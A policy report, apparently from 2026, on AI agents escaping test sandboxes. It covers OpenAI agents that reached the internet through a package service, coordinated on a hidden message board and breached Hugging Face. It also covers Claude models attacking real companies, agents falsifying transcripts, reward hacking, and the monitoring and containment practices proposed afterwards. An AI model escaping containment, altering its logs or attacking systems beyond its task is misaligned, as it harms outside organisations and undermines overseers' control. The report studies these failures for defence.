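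The right comparison depends on what the agent can reach. A model that answers questions on a machine with no network connection is close to the truck in the arena. The aeroplane is a better comparison for a model with tools and any route out, and the Hugging Face breach shows that developers can be wrong about whether a route exists. The premise therefore holds for agents with a possible way out, which may include some that their developers believe are isolated.

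Someone could accept all this and still think new rules are unnecessary because ordinary cyber security already covers it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take roughly this view because they consider AI systems "fundamentally IT systems". Alan Shark, who teaches public administration, offers support for it in Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)*, where he argues that segmentation, the old practice of dividing a network into separate zones, would have stopped the breach.

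The objection is mostly right about technique but weaker on who carries the risk. Under a security framework, each organisation decides how much risk to its own systems it will tolerate. A developer weighing a week of testing against a small chance of escape will count the damage to itself, and the eventual victim has no part in the decision. For this reason, Mogull (2026) compares the breach to an industrial accident in *Downwind of the Labs*, an essay for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product. Hugging Face, which Mogull describes as "simply downwind", had no contract with OpenAI covering the test.

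Mogull says governments regulate chemical plants because the consequences of what happens inside them can reach people outside. His advice to companies that run agents is still fairly conventional. He recommends strong isolation, independent monitoring, and a kill switch that works without the agent's cooperation. The analogy supports requiring developers to use such controls to protect outsiders, but it does not show that they need an entirely new kind of security.

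### Stronger models and weaker safeguards

Whether the strongest models are inside developers depends partly on how long developers keep models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that the gap has since become shorter. For GPT-5, the only documented period is three weeks of access for an outside tester, although OpenAI may have had the model for longer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

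A rule tied to release can miss the period when a developer's staff already have access to a model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Thirty days before the Mythos Preview announcement was 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had already had access to the model for 12 days.

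The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. Developers do use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of one in a virology trial. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes further differences between customer and staff access. Customers reach a model through an interface with limited permissions and logging, while staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to private code or let it direct other models. Stix and colleagues describe a possible case in which an agent reads the company's training code, writes a change and adds it to the shared codebase without waiting for a person.

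In 2025 this was largely conjecture, as Stix and colleagues at Apollo acknowledged, because they had no public evidence of what access developers gave their internal systems. Better evidence came a year later, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR was judging what could have happened, not reporting that it did, but it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about their use, which Stix and colleagues did not have.

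Some reasons for worrying about internal models have held up better than others. METR put theft first in 2025, but Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. Theft is therefore a good reason to secure a model early, but it does not make unreleased models a special case. Internal users are also employees whom the company knows and can vet, which gives it some protection it lacks with anonymous customers.

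### Slower research and exposed secrets

One objection to regulating this stage is that the rules could also restrict safety research. Kwon and Casper explain why research is hard to separate from a company's other work. A model that helps design its successor is both doing useful work for the company and taking part in an experiment. A research exemption that is too narrow may burden or discourage harmless experiments, while one that is too broad lets a company call almost anything research.

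Regulators could also leak valuable information about a model or how a company built it. METR accepted that openness can conflict with security and that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that if a company reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors may feel pressure to move theirs too.

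They propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public might learn that a company uses a model for coding and to generate training data. Auditors and regulators would learn, in confidence, how long agents run without a person steering them, or what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Delaney and colleagues would likewise put information about defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex, since publishing it would help those employees. Other industries already work this way. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear inspectors stationed at plants, and to drug companies that submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

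Tiered disclosure resolves most of the secrecy objection if the recipients keep the information confidential. Charnock and colleagues concede that it does not protect a company from embarrassment if regulators dislike what they read. Readers must also rely on the developer's own account unless someone checks it. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), external auditors and reviewers largely do not check the risks of internal use before release.

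The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a mandatory wait before a developer can use a new version of a model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version. It would last 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, partly because banning it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

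A ten-day delay looks minor. A ninety-day delay would be more than twice the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement, and it would hold up useful research along with risky research. OpenAI has accepted a similar tradeoff for itself, and writes that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Supporters of such rules would do better to argue that the delay is worthwhile than to claim that it has no downside. Its value depends on how often internal testing and use go wrong.

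### What an operator can control

A buyer's influence starts with the purchase. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, writes in GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* that ministries, central banks and utilities do not run tests of the most advanced models but are "downstream of them". They can decide what to buy, how to deploy it and when to switch it off. He suggests asking vendors where an agent runs, what it can reach when it fails and who can stop it. These questions are useful for assessing a product, but they give a ministry no control over a test in another country on a model it has never bought.

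Contracts can give buyers a little more oversight of testing inside the developer. In his article for Route Fifty, Shark recommends that governments require independent verification of a vendor's claims about isolation and disclosure of safety incidents that affect "the specific product" they have deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used two models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not released. A city running Sol could argue that a disclosure clause of this kind covered the incident, but it would have a much weaker case if only the unreleased model had been involved. A victim with no such contract could not rely on the clause in either case.

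The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write mainly for adopters and never claim to regulate AI laboratories, so this gap in their guidance is partly understandable. But they do advise developers to draw out "the full range of agent behaviours and skills". A developer who follows that advice with a very capable model may find exactly the ability that makes the test dangerous, and the agencies do not explain what to do next. Adoption guidance alone therefore cannot govern testing inside the developer. The EU AI Act may already reach further, since it may cover unreleased models, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

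### Testing and internal deployment are different

Most of this literature is about internal deployment, not tests like the hacking exercise at the start of this section or the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Whether the proposals cover such tests depends on how they define internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it broadly enough to include a model that only testers can use. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when a tool is not yet operational. Charnock and colleagues include models that are also on sale, but only if they do "privileged" work for the developer, such as AI research or running evaluations, so being evaluated would not be enough.

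Moving the starting point from release to internal deployment would still leave out some of the riskiest activity. The waiting period that annawang proposes explicitly allows safety testing from the first day. METR's advice to test earlier is sound, but following it means running dangerous tests when the developer knows less about the model.

The proposals for internal deployment can still help with testing. Stix and colleagues recommend a team to supervise internal deployment and a board above it, and the same bodies could authorise risky tests. Delaney and colleagues divide the risk of an agent misbehaving into means (whether it has the ability), motive (whether it has the inclination) and opportunity (whether its permissions and monitoring give it the chance). Serious harm requires all three. A high-capacity test increases the means by design, and the developer may not yet know much about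 the model's inclinations, so opportunity is the factor it can most directly reduce.

Kwon and Casper suggest that rules could start to apply based on what a system does rather than what the company calls it. One of their possible triggers is operating with reduced safeguards, which would cover the hacking exercise from its first hour, but regulators would have to rely on the developer to report it. A limit on the total computing power a model uses when it runs would be easier to verify, but it might apply to a large, harmless experiment and miss a small, dangerous one.

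OpenAI now starts its own process before internal deployment. It treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, evaluates both the model and its safeguards in each, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. During the research stage, which includes training and testing, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour.

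## Incidents during testing and internal use in 2026

In July 2026, agents broke out of a sandbox during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and then broke into Hugging Face. The monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on that test. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have each published an account, so outsiders can compare three versions of at least part of what happened.

### The test that led to the Hugging Face breach

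On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to attempt ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model will need on release. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release" in its first statement, on 21 July, but clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

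OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and switched off its misuse classifiers. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. The remaining safeguards were mostly meant to contain the agents, which had no direct internet access and were each meant to work alone. But the agents all shared a service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

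Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The set included 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments.

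The accounts differ on why the agents carried out the attack. In July, OpenAI wrote that they had been looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had the flags.

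Not every agent took part. Some described the attack as unethical in their logged reasoning and left the board. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing the hesitant agent alone might have recorded its hesitation but missed how easily another agent's message could overcome it.

### Who noticed, and when

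Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack on the company by an autonomous agent system but does not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts, and reported it to law enforcement. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so they used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

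The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the customer content they accessed was limited to five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this incident. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the package service and caused it to fail. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control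 of the service.

They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its supplier, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet early the next day.

The decision to restart was probably the most consequential in the sequence. The security team had closed the route it knew about, which would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software fault. But according to OpenAI, the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though another team had seen agents using it in May. Better isolation might have stopped the agents in July, as might a rule requiring anyone who sees an agent using the internet without permission to tell whoever can stop the test.

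On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not yet suspect its agents. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its systems, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of part of a research cluster. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the company that day. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

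Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" these earlier signals. OpenAI concedes much of this and says some of the signals should have led to an earlier response. But nobody outside the company has checked its account of who knew what. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the May incidents and OpenAI's handling of the breach. Hugging Face could confirm only what happened on its side.

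METR's independence also had limits. OpenAI decided which dates the review covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. There was so much material that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

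### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package service from the test environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too. A developer evidently cannot assume it knows where every copy of an experimental model is running.

OpenAI then paused some training and began monitoring the reasoning of its stronger models in all training and tests that involve tools. It also wrote new rules on who can stop a run. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on behaviour that nobody has seen before.

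OpenAI also estimates that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and harness can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, which suggests that removing the safeguards made a large difference. OpenAI had a reason to remove safeguards that would have hidden the models' capabilities, but it could have run a monitor throughout, because one that only observes would not have hidden them.

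Monitoring also depends on reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were always small and made it look as though the agent had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but anyone reconstructing an incident from a transcript would want to know which records an agent can alter.

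### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

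All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, the firm that later helped test Astra. The tasks asked Claude to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. The models ran without the usual misuse filters and monitoring but still had their safety training.

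In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network of systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

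In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar stresses that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic itself says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

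The company also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune. The company has since disclosed a fourth incident.

### Incidents at outside testers and in internal use

On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. The institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design this time and was again running without its cyber safeguards.

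Cases involving Meta and Google also arose at an outside testing firm, and another involved Australia's Medicare portal. Irregular and UK AISI both specialise in testing models, so a less experienced tester could well find models harder to contain.

There is less public evidence from internal deployment. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a long-horizon model, which can work on a single task for a long time. It published a post about safety measures for such models in the same week that it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it intentionally left those measures off during ExploitGym because it was testing cyber abilities. So a company can learn to protect itself from a model its staff use every day and still run a riskier test without the same protection.

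The table compares the incidents with the clearest timelines. It shows the number of days from the first known breach until the developer contacted the affected organisation.

| Incident | Stage | Was an outsider affected? | Who detected it? | Days until notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 13 May: an agent used an exposed Hugging Face user credential | Training | Yes, an account holder | An OpenAI team noticed related activity in late May | OpenAI gives no date |
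| OpenAI, 26 June to 5 July: agents took over the package service | Evaluation | No known breach, but JFrog's product had the flaw | OpenAI | 10, to JFrog |
| OpenAI, 11 to 13 July: Hugging Face breach | Evaluation | Yes | Hugging Face | 9 |
| Anthropic, from April: three organisations | Evaluation | Yes | Anthropic, in a later review | 88 to 117 for the earliest, and 3 after Anthropic found it |
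| UK AISI: Mythos 5 on the live internet | Evaluation | The model acted outside the test environment | UK AISI | Public report on 4 August |

Anthropic's figure is a range because the company gives only the month of the earliest incident. Both companies told the victims within days of learning what had happened. Most of the delay came before the companies discovered the incidents, when nobody at either one was looking for them.

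### Faulty set-ups and the agents' conduct

One way to separate human error from a model's conduct is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if staff had set up the test as they intended. In Anthropic's three incidents it would not have, because without an internet connection Claude could not have reached the real organisations, whatever it was inclined to do.

Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the model to behave as its developer intends. The company had told Claude that everything was simulated, which gave Claude some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. This is a good explanation of how the attacks began, but a weaker one of why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

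In a later assessment, Anthropic took a harsher view of its cybersecurity incidents, writing that its checks before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". It now tests models on a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. That seems better than only closing the connection, because a future test may have a different fault.

Anthropic also cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better, because the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. But this was a single run on a different task from the others, and the model had already broken into a company's application before it stopped. Anthropic accepts that it would need more testing to be confident.

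At OpenAI, the agents got past existing limits by using flaws the company did not know about, so their conduct explains more of what happened. OpenAI traces this conduct to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in ways its trainers did not intend. During training, some agents had earned rewards for copying hidden answers or probing the systems around them. This behaviour became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model, as did sharing data with other agents without permission.

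Human decisions also contributed to the breach. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, included tasks that may have had no solution, and restarted the tests after a serious warning. It describes the breach as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to accept given its own timeline. Agents reached the internet without permission in May, took over the package service in June and got out again in July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the service, using material that earlier agents had left behind. These events were connected, but the last one shows that the problem was not confined to one model.

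The UK AISI case may be the most direct evidence about conduct, because the institute had chosen to provide internet access. The strength of that evidence depends on how clearly the model was told what it was not allowed to do.

These explanations call for different remedies. A careful check of every network connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. The same check at OpenAI might have found that the package service offered a way out of the sandbox, but it could not have listed flaws that were still unknown. This limitation supports OpenAI's decision not to rely on sandboxing alone.

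Most of what the public knows about the causes of these incidents still comes from the developers. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It spent six days on site at OpenAI, and its work there did not cover the fixes.

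### Why the cases do not give a rate

One confirmed breach is enough to show that a test can harm people unconnected to it, and these cases involve more than one developer and several test environments. The public evidence doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they "do not establish an industry pattern". The later cases involve more companies, but the public still learns about an incident only if someone looks for it, recognises it and decides to disclose it. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had published. Hugging Face had the tools to catch an intrusion, while two of the organisations that Claude broke into didn't know it had happened. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a developer's tests have been safe.

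The available figures also count different things. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations across every run in which internet access was possible, and found them in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. UK AISI counted a broader category, unsanctioned actions, in a test where it had supplied internet access, and found them in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. UK AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but because the measures differ, neither rate can substitute for the other and averaging them would be meaningless.

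A rate is even harder to calculate for the agents at OpenAI. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack, but that percentage covers only agents that had already found the board. The 700 were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The agents also copied methods from one another and followed each other's instructions, so statistically they were closer to one large accident than to 700 independent ones.

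To estimate the actual incident rate, researchers would need to know how many high-capacity tests each developer runs and how many of those have a possible route out of the test environment. Every developer would also need to search its records in the same way, including records of tests that seemed to go well. Anthropic's review comes closest so far because it gives both the total number of tests and the number of incidents, but it covers only one company's cybersecurity tests.

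## Criteria for running a test safely

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while developers train and test agents, a stage that adoption guidance mostly leaves out. CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes it as the federal government's "most detailed cybersecurity guidance" on securing sandboxes during tests of AI models. That description is safer than the National Law Review's claim that the document is the first government effort to reduce the risks of agents, because NSA and CISA had already helped to write the Australian-led guidance in May.

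The US agencies write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. CISA says it is thinking particularly of unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", a situation close to what this report calls high-capacity internal testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment commented on the practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that NIST planned the group for organisations that develop and evaluate such agents. Some of the companies that would follow the practices therefore probably helped to shape them.

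### What counts as a control incident

The US agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator has imposed. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, and either define the task or keep people in control. In a test, the operator is whoever runs the test. An event counts as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

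A near-miss is an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, it would be a near-miss if staff discovered after a hacking exercise that the machines had an open internet connection that the agent never used.

A control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The Hugging Face breach was both, but an agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm without permission.

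If an agent under test reads a web page and follows an attacker's hidden instruction to upload its files, this is not a control incident, because "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source" as well as by the operator. Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, had made a similar distinction. It separated attacks on an AI system, such as planted instructions, from misuse and from malfunction, which included reward hacking.

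Distinguishing an attack from a model's own misbehavior is useful for an investigation, since a developer would respond to an attacker by blocking the attack and to a misbehaving model by examining its training. The distinction is less useful when an alarm first goes off, because the cause may still be unknown and the victim suffers the same damage either way. A developer should therefore stop the run first and classify the event later. Classification can also be awkward when the instruction comes from another agent. In July, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to attack Hugging Face and went ahead after a second agent, which was neither the operator nor an outside attacker, posted "GO". Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, the sensible reading is that the group acted without instruction and that this was a control incident.

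All three of Anthropic's incidents can be read as control incidents, even though the company had told Claude that it was offline when it was not. The limits that matter are those that define the "intended task scope", and nobody at Anthropic intended an attack on a real company. The definition also does not require an agent to know that it is crossing a limit. Still, Claude had been told to attack a fictional company, so one could argue that an agent attacking a real company of the same name was following instructions. The case for calling these control incidents is weakest for an agent that never had any reason to doubt what its developer told it.

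Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured and the agent finds a connection, while the claim "You do not have internet access" is then no use. The US agencies also want developers to tell agents what is in scope and what is off limits, but they give no advice on whether to phrase limits as instructions or claims.

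An agent that uses a permission somebody left open by mistake is easier to classify. The US agencies list "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" among their examples of control incidents, so the agent's action can count as an incident even if the developer was careless. It is harder to decide whether the action was "significant". When Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found that models had used various configuration errors without compromising anything outside. Opening a stray folder to finish a task is probably not significant, but taking an administrator's password is. Many cases will fall in between, and because limits can be "implicit", a developer can decide afterwards which ones it had in mind.

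The definitions also leave the counting unclear. A thousand runs on a machine with an open connection could be one near-miss or a thousand.

### Preparing a test

The US agencies advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The first practice covers technical controls. Under it, a developer gives each agent only the access its task needs and, where possible, runs it on disposable machines. Agents communicate only through intended channels, and any network traffic passes through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved addresses. The developer also looks for ways an agent could keep itself running, especially by copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running the model where nobody is monitoring it.

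Disposable machines might have helped OpenAI on 19 July, when agents reused material that earlier agents had left behind. A list of approved addresses would have helped less, because it would very likely have included the package service the agents used to get out.

Developers have since adopted stricter rules on internet access. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models only without live internet access. It runs sandboxes inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers in software, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. By default, Anthropic allows no outside connection in cyber tests except to the model itself. It makes exceptions for tests that need the internet, if it can work out with the tester how to detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

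Anthropic also wants testers to test the sandbox before using it. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The US agencies similarly recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls, but would use AI only where actions outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems. That caution is sensible because the trial itself tests a dangerous ability. A second sandbox reduces the risk, although it could share a flaw with the first.

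Under one of Anthropic's rules, testers should confirm that every task is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for a workaround, as may have happened at OpenAI in July. The federal practices have no clear equivalent. The rule is hard to apply to the most difficult problems, whose answers may be unknown. Anthropic also deliberately breaks it in the misconfigured exercise it now uses to test models, and such a test needs especially strong containment.

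The second practice is to prepare the staff. A developer decides in advance how to recognise an incident and score its severity, runs drills, and gives outsiders a way to report problems. It has independent auditors assess its controls. Before a run, it carries out a structured risk assessment and starts only if senior leadership finds the risk acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work but assumes that the runs are alike. OpenAI's July tests used models with different levels of persistence, so a single assessment could easily have understated the risk from some of them.

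### Detecting and stopping an agent

The third practice is monitoring for unexpected activity. The developer sets a written boundary for each agent, then monitors the model, the harness, the machine and the network. The US agencies suggest placing "canaries" to detect agents that have escaped. A canary might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it sets off an alarm.

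The fourth practice is to check and protect monitors, because they can fail or be attacked. Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs. Staff should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's output, so the US agencies advise developers to treat that output as a possible attack on the monitor.

Before the incidents, Anthropic relied largely on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence, and for most tests it reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

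Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used for the activity it covers.

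On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs. This rule would have required staff to pause the activity unless they had ruled out a real violation within 30 minutes. A pause at that point would have given the agents about five fewer hours to collect passwords and keys. Half an hour is still a long time for agents, one of which had given another a six-minute deadline. Blocking an action before it runs is safer, provided the classifier recognises the action as dangerous.

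OpenAI has also proposed automatically pausing any training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This protects against unread alerts but not against bad judgement. It would probably not have stopped the run behind the 27 June alert, because people responded to that alert and let the run continue.

The fifth practice is to keep the evidence when something goes wrong. The developer preserves the model's weights, intermediate versions, the test environment and logs that an agent cannot alter, including records of actions that the system refused. These records are easy to throw away, but they show what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts and cross-check them with a model from a different family, probably because related models may miss the same things.

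The sixth practice is to shut the activity down by stopping the affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, revoking any credentials the agents obtained, and removing hidden code or communication channels. The US agencies also want a policy for shutting down a run when its monitor fails or someone tampers with it, so that the run does not continue unobserved.

A developer can pause "similar agents" only if it knows where they are, and in July OpenAI had overlooked one version of its research model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's September proposals would make it easier to trace every use of a misaligned model, including its use to generate training data or grade other models.

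### Restarting after an incident

The seventh practice, the only one on recovery, covers the decision to restart, which went most clearly wrong at OpenAI. Before restarting, a developer rebuilds its systems from versions it has verified, repairs or reports the flaws the agent used, and checks that the monitors and shutdown controls work. It then confirms that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Finally, it records who decided to restart and what risk they accepted.

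A replay before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July might well have confirmed that the route OpenAI knew about was closed, but the agents would still have found another. Investigating similar agents, as advised, might have helped more, because it could have led responders to the message board that a different team had seen in May.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI was by then running its own campaign to find such flaws. A developer that waited until it had found every flaw would never restart, so the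 decision depends on whether the other safeguards would contain an agent that found one first.

Incidents during training require extra care. If a monitor catches an agent escaping and the developer gives that attempt a low score, the model may learn not to escape, or it may learn to escape without alerting the monitor. The US agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", a fix that neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic modified its new classifier for this reason before using it in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to hide its plans.

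A developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The company then resumed training from a version that had not yet learned to do this and changed the training tasks.

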